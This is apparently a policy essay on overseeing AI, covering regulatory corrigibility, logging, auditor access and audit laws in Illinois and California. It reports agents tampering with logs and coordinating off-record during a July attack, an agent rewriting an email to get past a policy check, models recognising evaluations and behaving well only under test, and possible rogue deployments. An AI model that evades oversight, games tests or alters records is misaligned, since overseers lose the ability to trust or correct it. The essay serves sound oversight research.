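Tran's conditions for authoritative corrigibility run from a recorded challenge to the practical power to act on it. To check whether an organisation meets them, Tran would trace a particular concern through its records of decisions to a named decision-maker, a reply and, if the concern was justified, a change in practice. An audit office shows only that a route for concerns might exist. A cancelled project proves little, because the organisation may have cancelled it to save money. A hospital that keeps its model after a complaint can still pass, as long as it documents its reasons and safeguards and can revisit the decision.

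By this test, the Illinois law does little for ordinary people. Anyone will be able to report a critical safety incident, so there is a way to record a challenge and an authority to receive it. But officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The Act doesn't require them to answer, and they can't order a change to the model. Safety staff at a large developer get somewhat more, because the company must offer them an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates on what it has done, though these updates come from the company they are complaining about.

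A broader test comes from Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, who grades whole regimes on six questions drawn mostly from political theory:

- **Legitimacy:** do the people bound by decisions get public reasons they could reasonably accept?
- **Accountability:** can an independent body get information, demand an explanation and impose consequences?
- **Corrigibility:** can anyone outside correct or halt the system? Rost is asking about institutions here, so this is closer to correctability.
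- **Non-domination:** can the people affected effectively contest decisions?
- **Subsidiarity:** does each power sit at the lowest level that can use it well?
- **Resilience:** does the regime keep working when one part fails?

The possible grades are strong, adequate, strained and failing. Rost applied them in April 2026 to six regimes:

| Regime | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
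|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
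| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The FDA does best because it can order recalls, demand changes and withdraw permission to sell a device. The UK institute has skilled staff who test frontier models, but it fails on corrigibility because it can't compel a developer to disclose anything, change a model or delay a release.

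The nuclear inspectors are included for comparison because people often propose an international AI agency modeled on theirs. They get a strong grade for accountability partly because they can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium. AI testers, by contrast, can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

These grades are one person's judgement, and the "strained" grade for the voluntary commitments looks wrong. Rost asks whether external mechanisms exist to correct or halt a system and finds none for the commitments, but grades them "strained" because developers can correct themselves. Rost admits that a reviewer could argue for "failing", which fits the question better. The table also predates the Illinois and New York start dates, so it can't show how the newer state laws work in practice. The six questions are more useful than the grades, particularly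 the one on non-domination, because a designer can easily write a complete table of powers that gives none to the people the system affects.

### Developers judging themselves

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that a party governing itself isn't governing at all. Refereeing a match or licensing drivers, for example, only works if someone other than the team or driver makes the judgement. On this view, a developer's safety framework can be good risk management but can't count as governance, because the developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

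Sawaf accepts that overseers need deep access to a system but rejects the usual objection that only its developer can see enough to oversee it. Bank supervisors and drug regulators, for example, examine companies from within without working for them. To the objection that an internal team might catch errors better than any outsider, Sawaf replies that nobody can verify this if the team is the only judge of its own work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, made the same point in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, saying that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework".

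This is convincing for the power to declare a system safe, but much less convincing for the power to stop it. Stopping a system works no matter who orders it, and the attacks in July ended because OpenAI's own staff shut down the runs. Developers should therefore have the power to stop their systems, and often a duty to do so, but they should not make the final decision on whether it is safe to continue.

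Sawaf also requires a framework to handle every kind of threat, from a chatbot's bad advice to AI systems acting on their own, and gives no credit for handling only some of them. No existing framework passes this test, so it is little help to a legislature choosing between an audit law and no law.

Sawaf instead proposes a separate layer of software, outside the developer's control, that would check everything passing between a model and its users against public rules. Nobody has shown that this would work. The layer would also have to cover internal tests to catch a case like July's, in which the agents had no users.

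### When overseers can't keep up with the system

Independent overseers may still fail if the system is far more capable than they are. A companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), argues that oversight has always relied on overseers and those they oversee having roughly equal understanding. It compares a central bank with a hypothetical superintelligent AI given a limited role in government.

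Elected politicians can hold a central bank to account by seeing what it does, making its leaders explain themselves, and replacing those leaders. These checks are fairly independent of one another. If the bank publishes little about its reasoning, a committee can still question the governor and notice that inflation is too high.

With the superintelligent system, all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance for themselves. If they can't follow its reasoning, publishing that reasoning doesn't help, questioning the system produces answers they can't assess, and they don't know when to impose a penalty. A second committee with the same limits would add little protection. The investigators of the July attack had a smaller version of this problem when they relied on one of the models involved to read the transcripts.

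One objection is that Rost fixed the result in advance by judging something defined as beyond understanding by standards from democratic theory that require people to understand their rulers. Rost replies that the standards aren't designed to fail everything, since they give varied results for existing institutions. This answers only part of the objection, because varied results for courts and central banks don't show that the standards suit a superintelligence. Rost accepts that some failures may reveal limits in the theory. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet read from reasoning they could never follow. Much of the problem becomes one of engineering if better tools can turn the second kind into the first.

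Rost's other paper gives the more practical reply that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. In the six regimes, corrigibility seemed to depend more on good institutional design than on the AI's capability. The evidence is thin because the most capable systems in the sample also had the weakest institutions, and Rost says six cases can't separate the two explanations.

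Overseers could rely on shutdown triggers they can recognise without understanding the system, such as a model reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. These triggers help only while the system can't hide them or resist the shutdown, which is a reason to set up the powers to inspect, stop and change it early, while people can still check whether they work.

### Governments abusing their powers

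Taking powers away from developers usually means giving them to a government, which can misuse them. The clearest recent example began as a contract dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic. The department wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems.

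The department argued that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that commanders can't depend on a tool whose maker might object to how they use it. Anthropic replied that the department was free to buy from someone else, and that the government was using a security power to punish the company for its position on AI safety.

In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to succeed in showing unlawful retaliation. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate statute while that case continued. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concerned different legal powers and the appeals court weighed the harm to each side without finally deciding whether the designation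 was lawful.

The department has a good argument for cancelling a contract, since any customer may decide that a supplier's terms don't suit it. But the designation also affects what other companies can buy from Anthropic for their government work. Using a power that broad should require evidence that the product is dangerous, which a disagreement over contract terms doesn't provide.

Even people wary of governments should prefer giving them a narrow power to stop AI systems to leaving the decision with developers, who have their own reasons to carry on. The power should come with a trigger based on what the system has done, a requirement for written reasons, a fast appeal to a court and an expiry date. Courts can still oversee the power when governments say that evidence is secret or an emergency can't wait, because a judge can hear secret evidence in private and review an emergency order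 after it takes effect.

Expiry dates on emergency powers have a long history. Rome limited its dictators to six months, and Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned within sixteen days. Rost notes that this depended on political pressure as well as the legal limit, and that modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies. The health regulator's order in the hospital table therefore lapses after 30 days, and a court can review any renewal.

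## Keeping records and granting access so that a system can be checked

The patient-safety office in the hospital example may open the triage model's records within two working days of a complaint. That power is of little use if the software saved each patient's place in the queue but not the symptoms the nurse typed in. An auditor looking for other misjudged patients, an investigator trying to explain the misjudgment and a lawyer suing on a patient's behalf would all need those symptom entries, and none of them could recreate them afterwards.

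Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that much of the evidence closest to an incident exists only for a moment and that operators rarely save it. This evidence includes the full text the model was given when it answered and its activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. Other evidence lasts but changes. Staff edit the documents a model searches, and a provider may update the model without telling anyone, after which nobody can repeat the original test. Operators therefore have to decide what to save before they know what will go wrong.

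### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused ideas. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to meet that goal. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from the evidence. If a law orders an audit of a system that isn't auditable, the auditor will have little to report.

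Auditability also differs from explainability. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, argue that outsiders with the necessary documents, data and logs can assess a system against a standard even if nobody can explain its inner workings. Regulators therefore don't have to wait until researchers understand how large models work.

Nian and colleagues set five conditions for an audit of an AI agent to reach a verdict that stands up. Each can fail while the other four hold:

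- Action recoverability: the auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. A log fails if it notes that the agent queried a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes retries, refusals and handovers. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log has only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the check.
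- Policy checkability: the record contains the facts that the rule depends on. If a tool requires the user's approval and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't establish either compliance or a breach.
- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can follow the chain of delegation. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. A log of B's call alone leaves out A, which started it.
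- Evidence integrity: nobody can alter the record unnoticed. A complete log in an ordinary database fails if an administrator can quietly edit it.

The policy condition matters most in practice to people who write rules. One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, no matter how many events the log contains. So drafters should ask, for each conduct rule, which log entry would prove a breach. For example, the hospital's model must ignore patients' insurance, and nobody can check that it does without a record of which facts it received about each patient.

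This works only for rules a machine can check, such as a ban on using a tool without approval. A rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer takes judgement to apply, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

### What to record, who keeps it and for how long

Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that books scans. A usable record of one booking would contain at least the following.

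| Item | Entry for one booking | What it could settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An exact identifier and the date of the last update | Whether a retest uses the same model |
| Instruction | The doctor's request and the hospital's standing instructions | Whether the agent did what people asked |
| Inputs | The patient notes and guidelines the agent read | Whether the error began in the data |
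| Tool calls | Each call to the booking system, with its full contents, result and time | What the agent did, including failed attempts |
| Permissions | What the agent had authority to do, and who granted it | Whether it exceeded its authority |
| Outputs | The booking and the message to the patient | What harm followed |
| Human approvals | Who approved the booking, and what they saw | Whether a person had a real chance to stop it |

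The hospital would hold most of these records, but the developer has the model's weights, its training data and the history of its updates. A duty on only one of them would leave a gap, so both need one. Verma and colleagues cite research finding that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, and the logs must be kept for at least six months.

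Six months of logs would have been enough to investigate the July attack, since about ten weeks passed between the agents' first request to one another and OpenAI's discovery of the Hugging Face credentials. A company that deleted logs after 30 days would have lost the record of how the attack began. But an injured patient may not learn for years that a scan went to the wrong person, so six months can be too short. A reasonable compromise would be to keep routine logs for a fixed period, keep logs of consequential decisions for as long as someone could sue, and suspend all deletion at the first sign of an incident.

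The agent should have no way to edit the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to tamper with logs in the July case. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect the software that records what AI systems do as carefully as their most critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour. In practice that means sending each entry straight to a separate machine that neither the agent nor the team running it controls.

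### How a chain of hashes exposes an altered entry

A cryptographic hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as its fingerprint. If anyone changes a single character of the record, the string comes out different, and there is no practical way to construct another record with the same string. A log can use this to link its entries:

1. The recording software hashes the first entry.
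2. It combines that hash with the second entry and hashes the two together. It does the same for every later entry, so that hash *n* = H(hash *n* − 1, entry *n*), where H is the hash function.
3. At regular intervals, it signs the latest hash with a secret key and sends it to an outsider, such as the health regulator.
4. Somebody later edits entry 40 out of 100, changing "chest pain" to "cough". An auditor who recalculates hash 40 gets a different result from the one in the log.
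5. A more careful forger recalculates hashes 40 to 100 as well, so the log is consistent again. But hash 100 no longer matches the regulator's copy.

Without the outside copy or the signature, the chain exposes a forger only if they fail to recalculate the hashes that follow the altered entry. These safeguards let the regulator check the log without trusting the hospital. The regulator needs only the hash until a dispute arises, so it doesn't have to hold any patient's notes before then. The chain cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that was never logged.

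Keeping such records need not add much delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they take effect. It checks each call against the rules, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, the whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which could be a nuisance in a busy hospital. Its records also identify the agent that made a call more reliably than they identify whoever set the task.

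Common practice seems far behind. Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted the model's input without checking it. These are security flaws, so the count is only an indirect measure of auditability, but a system that lets an intruder run commands is unlikely to have trustworthy logs. They developed both the scanner and Aegis themselves, looked only at open-source projects, and have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

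If logs are lost, faint statistical patterns planted in each agent's text can help identify which agent wrote what. In a test with all the agents' names removed, this method identified the right agent less than a quarter of the time. Other methods were right about 4% of the time at best, so this is progress, but it cannot replace a log.

### What even a perfect record cannot establish

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, try to calculate responsibility from tamper-evident records. In their system, every agent signs each message and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. The system stores the messages in a hash-chained record. After an accident, it discards commands that had no effect, then reruns events without each remaining command in turn to see whether the accident still happens. It also compares each agent's conduct with duties that the operator registered beforehand. An agent is culpable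 only if it both breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

Du and Chen prove that an agent whose recorded conduct complied with its duties is never found culpable, even if other agents conspire to make it a cause of the accident, and that the system can identify the conspirators. They also prove that deleting evidence after the record is sealed leaves a gap, which the system flags along with the author of the missing message, and that the deletion can't produce a clean acquittal.

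The guarantees rest on three assumptions. The first is that investigators can rerun the system exactly. They usually can't do this with a commercial model on someone else's servers, and in that case the method gives only statistical support. The second is that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. The July agents' message board would have broken this assumption. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record in simulations, the method missed some of the responsibility but never attributed any to the wrong agent. The third is that nobody has stolen a signing key.

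Du and Chen's completeness result concerns honest mistakes. They prove that if rule-following agents can make mistakes, no test based only on the record can both clear all rule-following conduct and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Suppose the triage model follows every registered duty and weighs the symptoms as the protocol requires, but still puts a woman with a heart attack in the middle of the queue. To catch every harmful error like this, an auditor would have to work out which answers were wrong by diagnosing the patients, which was the model's task. The record can establish that the model kept to its duties, but the hospital needs outside facts, such as what later happened to its patients, to find out whether those duties were good enough.

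The finding of culpability therefore depends heavily on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard but not the facts of their simulated incidents, the finding flipped in 69.8% of cases. Their other evidence comes from simulated robots and from language models solving school mathematics problems. In one test, forged entries framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts when the records were unsigned, but had no effect on the verdict when the records were signed.

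### What each level of access lets an outsider conclude

Outsiders also need permission to examine the system. Their access is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but "grey-box" is used inconsistently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to a deployed system's logs, instructions and tool calls, but not to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean limited access to those internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with training data, source code and company documents. A contract or statute should therefore list the materials that outsiders may examine instead of using the label.

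| Access | What an outsider can conclude | What remains uncertain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | That it can do something, or treats two groups differently | Whether it has a hidden behaviour that no query triggered | People can copy a model or extract training data through its answers |
| Reading its reasoning and logs | What a system did, in what order, and the reasons it wrote down | Whether those were its real reasons, and what in training produced them | Exposure of users' private data |
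| Examining weights and activations | Whether its internal workings fit its answers, and whether there are signs of a backdoor | How far a finding applies to new situations | Theft of the model |
| Interviewing staff and reading internal documents | What people knew, and why they decided as they did | Anything staff don't know or won't say | Exposure of trade secrets |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate differences in access with a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs for a malicious instruction or a corrupted document, but can't inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether somebody poisoned the training data. A regulator that sees only the assistant's answers has to experiment on an imitation of the model and can reach only a low-confidence conclusion.

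Extra access helps auditors more with some questions than with others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, how far they could see into a model, and how many queries they could make.

More queries improved the measurement of bias far more than access to the model's internals did. Bias here means the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the internals reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors. The hospital could therefore learn a good deal about how its model treats older women from a large set of past cases, without seeing the weights.

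A second task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. They improved only when they could see further into the model.

Results for detecting lies by four large language models fell in between. An auditor's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing on average. But auditors with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. Finding no lies is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest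 in general, even when the auditor has full access.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over these resources. For example, a company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead. That would be a fair exchange in a bias audit, but an auditor who suspects the company of substituting answers should refuse it. The bias and cheating experiments used small artificial classifiers, so the numbers won't carry over directly to a frontier model.

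Outsiders can't answer some questions by testing a public model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. The conclusion about shutdown depends on the companies' internal safeguards, which outsiders can't see by querying a chatbot.

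### Secrecy, privacy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A competitor could use their trade secrets, and a thief with the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Detailed logs also conflict with privacy laws that require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Redaction, encryption and restricted viewing can help, but Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

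Supervised access on the company's premises solves part of the problem, because the outsider can read sensitive material without taking a copy away. It worked for the July investigation, but the visit was short and the company set the terms. A regime could keep supervised access but set the length of the visit and the list of materials by law.

When a company removes sensitive passages from a published report, a reviewer who has read the full version can state whether the removals affected the conclusions. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they don't have to rely on the company alone. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted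 copy and discussed the redactions publicly.

A review of redactions does not cover evidence that a company never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in another Anthropic report. But that report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details.

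The four-company assessment had a larger gap. Any participant could withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its private information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future. Requirements to announce every withdrawal and to list every redaction with a reason would be easy to adopt. The company could also give the regulator a hash of the unredacted report, so that a judge who later orders the full version can check whether it is the one the reviewer read.

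## Setting up an audit and keeping the auditor independent

Even if an auditor can read every record in the hospital, someone must decide what to examine, what standard to apply, when to look, who will read the conclusions and what the hospital must do about them. A company that controls these decisions can get a favourable audit without anyone lying. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, some auditors will also lie, as an experiment with polluting factories in India showed.

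### The company, the model or the product

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, divide audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit covers the developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility. A model audit tests a model after its initial training, before anyone adapts it for a particular job. An application audit follows a finished product in use. For the triage system, the three would look like this:

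| Audit | What the auditor would examine | What the auditor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who approves a release, where the training data came from, who deals with complaints | A faulty model from a careful company |
| Model | Accuracy on standard cases, performance on odd inputs, whether queries can extract patients' data | Problems that come from the way a hospital uses the model |
| Application | Where patients came in the queue, and what happened to them afterwards | The cause of an error, and the same error in other hospitals |

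Mökander and colleagues want governance auditors to check the release process, create an audit trail of how the developer made the model, and map who is responsible for what. They accept that this does little to directly address discrimination or users' excessive trust in a model. But only a governance audit had much chance of exposing OpenAI's weakness in June, when on-call staff knew about the agents' messages and let the test continue. Testing the model would have shown what the agents could do, but not how staff handled alerts.

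The hardest part of a model audit is choosing the tests, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Mökander and colleagues would test only properties that are relevant to a specific risk, carry over to later uses and can be tested with existing tools. They also warn that some benchmarks are so narrow or easy that they exaggerate what a model can do.

Mökander and colleagues call the choice between auditing applications and auditing the underlying models a false one. People come to harm through applications, but some faults are much easier to deal with at the source. A hospital that discovers its model misjudges older women can't repair the training data, and every other hospital using the model has the same fault. Still, three separate audits would be excessive for a narrow triage tool. One audit of the application, with a right to question the developer about its data, would probably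 find most of the important faults.

A company's own staff can carry out any of these audits, and they usually see more than an outsider would. But managers can ignore internal findings that threaten the business, which is one reason Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors at all three levels.

### Criteria and timing

An auditor can check a system against a fixed list of requirements (a compliance audit) or ask more openly what could go wrong with it (a risk audit). Mökander and colleagues lean towards risk audits for developers and general models, because nobody can write a standard that covers every use of such a model. They prefer compliance audits for finished products. A company can't clearly fail a risk audit, so a legislature that wants to fine developers needs a fixed standard, even an incomplete one.

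An earlier draft of California's SB 813 gave the job of writing that standard to a state commission, which would have set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The version that passed drops both standards. It requires a state agency to set criteria for auditors, and each auditor that applies for the state's credential proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

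In Illinois, auditors will check whether a large developer complies with the state's act, which requires the developer to follow its own safety framework. A developer that promises little and keeps good records should pass easily. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on a stronger rule, which would require independent verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, to standards that an independent verification organization considers adequate.

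An audit before release can prevent harm, but the auditor can only guess at how people will use the system. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become sophisticated while monitoring afterwards remained underdeveloped. An annual audit doesn't fill the gap, since a developer may release several models between audits. Mökander and colleagues want continuous audits of applications. In the hospital, this could mean checking a sample of the queue every month, and again whenever the developer retrains the model.

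### How many records to check

Suppose, for illustration, that the triage model makes a dangerous error in 0.1% of cases and an auditor checks 1,000 records drawn at random. If the records are independent, the chance that none contains the error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so more than a third of honest and competent auditors would find nothing. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the auditor needs a sample size *n* large enough to bring 0.999^*n* below 0.05, which is about 3,000 records.

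By the same arithmetic, an auditor who checks *n* records and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean records, that limit is 0.3%. In a department that sees 100,000 patients a year, a rate just under the limit would still mean nearly 300 dangerous errors a year.

Knowing which records to check helps an auditor more than a bigger sample. Suppose all the errors affect older women with chest pain, who make up 2% of patients, and the error rate among them is 5%. An auditor who checks 59 of their records has a 95% chance of finding an error. A random sample of all patients would need about 3,000 records for the same chance, so a nurse who mentions the pattern spares the auditor from checking more than 2,900.

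All these figures depend on the records being independent. If an auditor's 1,000 test cases are really 100 cases reworded ten times each, and the model treats all ten versions alike, the chance of finding the error drops from 63% to about 10%. The auditor must also recognise an error when they see it. An auditor who notices only half of the dangerous placements has a 39% chance of finding any in 1,000 records. Auditors can deal with both problems by drawing more varied cases and getting doctors to review them.

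### When a model behaves differently under test

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in the audit as it does in ordinary use. That assumption is safe for the triage model, a scoring program that gives the same symptoms the same score whoever enters them, but much less safe for an AI agent. According to the article in Issues in Science and Technology, there is now direct evidence that frontier models can recognise an evaluation and work out its purpose.

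Suppose an agent goes wrong in 0.1% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its error rate under test is then 0.01%. A thousand tests have about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000. If the agent recognises every test, no number of tests will expose the fault. The upper limit given by the 3/*n* rule would still fall as the auditor ran more tests, but it would apply only to the agent's behaviour in audits.

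Gasser and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. With AI, they argue, no engineer needs to intend the deception, because a system trained to score well can learn to deceive. They overstate the problem, though, when they claim that models learn from an evaluation while it is going on. A model's weights normally stay fixed during an audit, so it learns from the audit mostly through later training. Auditors can limit this by keeping test cases secret, retiring them after use and forbidding developers to train on them.

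Keeping a test secret only works for a while, though. Gasser and colleagues point out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data. They suggest watching for signs that a test is no longer reliable, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, or scores that rise while results in real use don't. They would also give every major evaluation framework an expiry date and use several evaluators with different incentives. Expiry dates are sensible if someone has a replacement ready. Otherwise the auditor may be left with no test, which could be worse than a weak test with known faults.

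A more direct remedy is to audit what the system did when nobody was testing it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. An AI auditor can similarly sample logs from real use and compare the error rate with the rate under test. If the agent misbehaves in one real task in a thousand but in none of 10,000 tests, that difference is itself an important finding. But a model has no such logs before release, so an audit at that stage should lead to a weaker conclusion than one after six months of use.

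### What the auditor may see, conclude and publish

An auditor can't honestly conclude more than the available evidence supports, so the law or the contract should specify, before work starts, what the auditor can access. Mökander and colleagues would give governance auditors the fullest access, including to staff, premises and internal documents. According to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's move to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Such access would be a big improvement on the terms of the July investigation, but a company can withdraw a pledge when an audit becomes uncomfortable.

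Accountants distinguish between two levels of assurance. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state that something complies with a standard. To give limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. AI auditors need the same distinction, because many readers will take "we found no problems" to mean that there are none. An auditor who checks 1,000 triage records and finds no dangerous errors could report that such errors probably occur in fewer than 0.3% of cases. Reporting that "the model is safe" would give false assurance, and a hospital that believed it might stop listening to its nurses.

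Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that financial audits are "rituals of verification", which reassure people more than they uncover fraud. The criticism applies to any AI audit that a company can't fail. Reassurance has some value, since it lets people who don't trust each other do business, but it should come from an audit that the company had a real chance of failing. One way to judge an auditor is to check whether it has ever published an unfavourable report, and whether anything happened afterwards.

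Audit reports usually stay private. Mökander and colleagues would give the full version to the developer's managers and directors, and write separate reports for regulators and for companies that build on the model. But they also describe a case for publication. After researchers published evidence that commercial face-analysis systems were less accurate at identifying the sex of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men, the companies quickly improved their systems, which suggests they could have done so earlier. Publishing details of an unfixed security flaw would help attackers, so a good rule would require immediate publication of the conclusion and allow only the dangerous details to be held back until the company has fixed the flaw.

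An audit also needs a rule about what happens after the auditor reports. Mökander and colleagues leave it to the developer to act on the findings. A stricter regime could give the developer 30 days to fix each fault or explain in writing why it won't, and have the auditor return to check. The deadline matters most for dull findings, such as an alert sent to an inbox nobody reads, because companies have little other reason to fix those quickly.

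### The annual audit in Illinois

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers in much the same way, but Illinois also requires an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this as the state's most notable addition, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) calls it the first requirement of its kind.

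From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to hire one. According to National Law Review, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts. They assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

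This is mainly a governance audit against fixed criteria. An auditor could find that a developer ran every test promised in its framework without judging whether the tests were any good. "Substantial compliance" also leaves room for judgement about how many lapses are too many. The findings have some force because the act makes a developer liable to a penalty for breaking its own framework, and the attorney general could use an audit report as evidence.

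The first audits may not reveal much. In Illinois, the duty to have a framework and the duty to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who started work in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with the state's rules to examine. But California already requires developers to publish frameworks, so the auditor could examine how well they followed those.

### California's register and credential

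California has regulated AI auditors before requiring anyone to use them. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), the register law, defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. "State law" presumably means California's, because auditors who register must list the California laws they work under. A laboratory that only measures what a model can do, without assessing any legally required controls, seems to fall outside the definition, so much of the testing that matters most for frontier models might not require registration.

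Mondaq gives conflicting dates for the register's opening, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. The executive order sets the December deadline for AB 1405's section of the Government Code, which covers the register. The May deadline is for a separate section, added by SB 813, on criteria for independent verification organizations.

| Step | Date in the statute | Date after the executive order |
|---|---|---|
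| Agency publishes criteria for independent verification organizations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors may no longer offer, sell or conduct covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

For about 13 months, then, auditors will be able to register without having to.

Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor gives the agency its name, its certifications, a description of its services and a standard procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. The agency publishes this with a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditor. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules after giving it a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem.

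The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though a reasonable fee doesn't count by itself.
- It may not audit a system or process that it helped to design, build or run.
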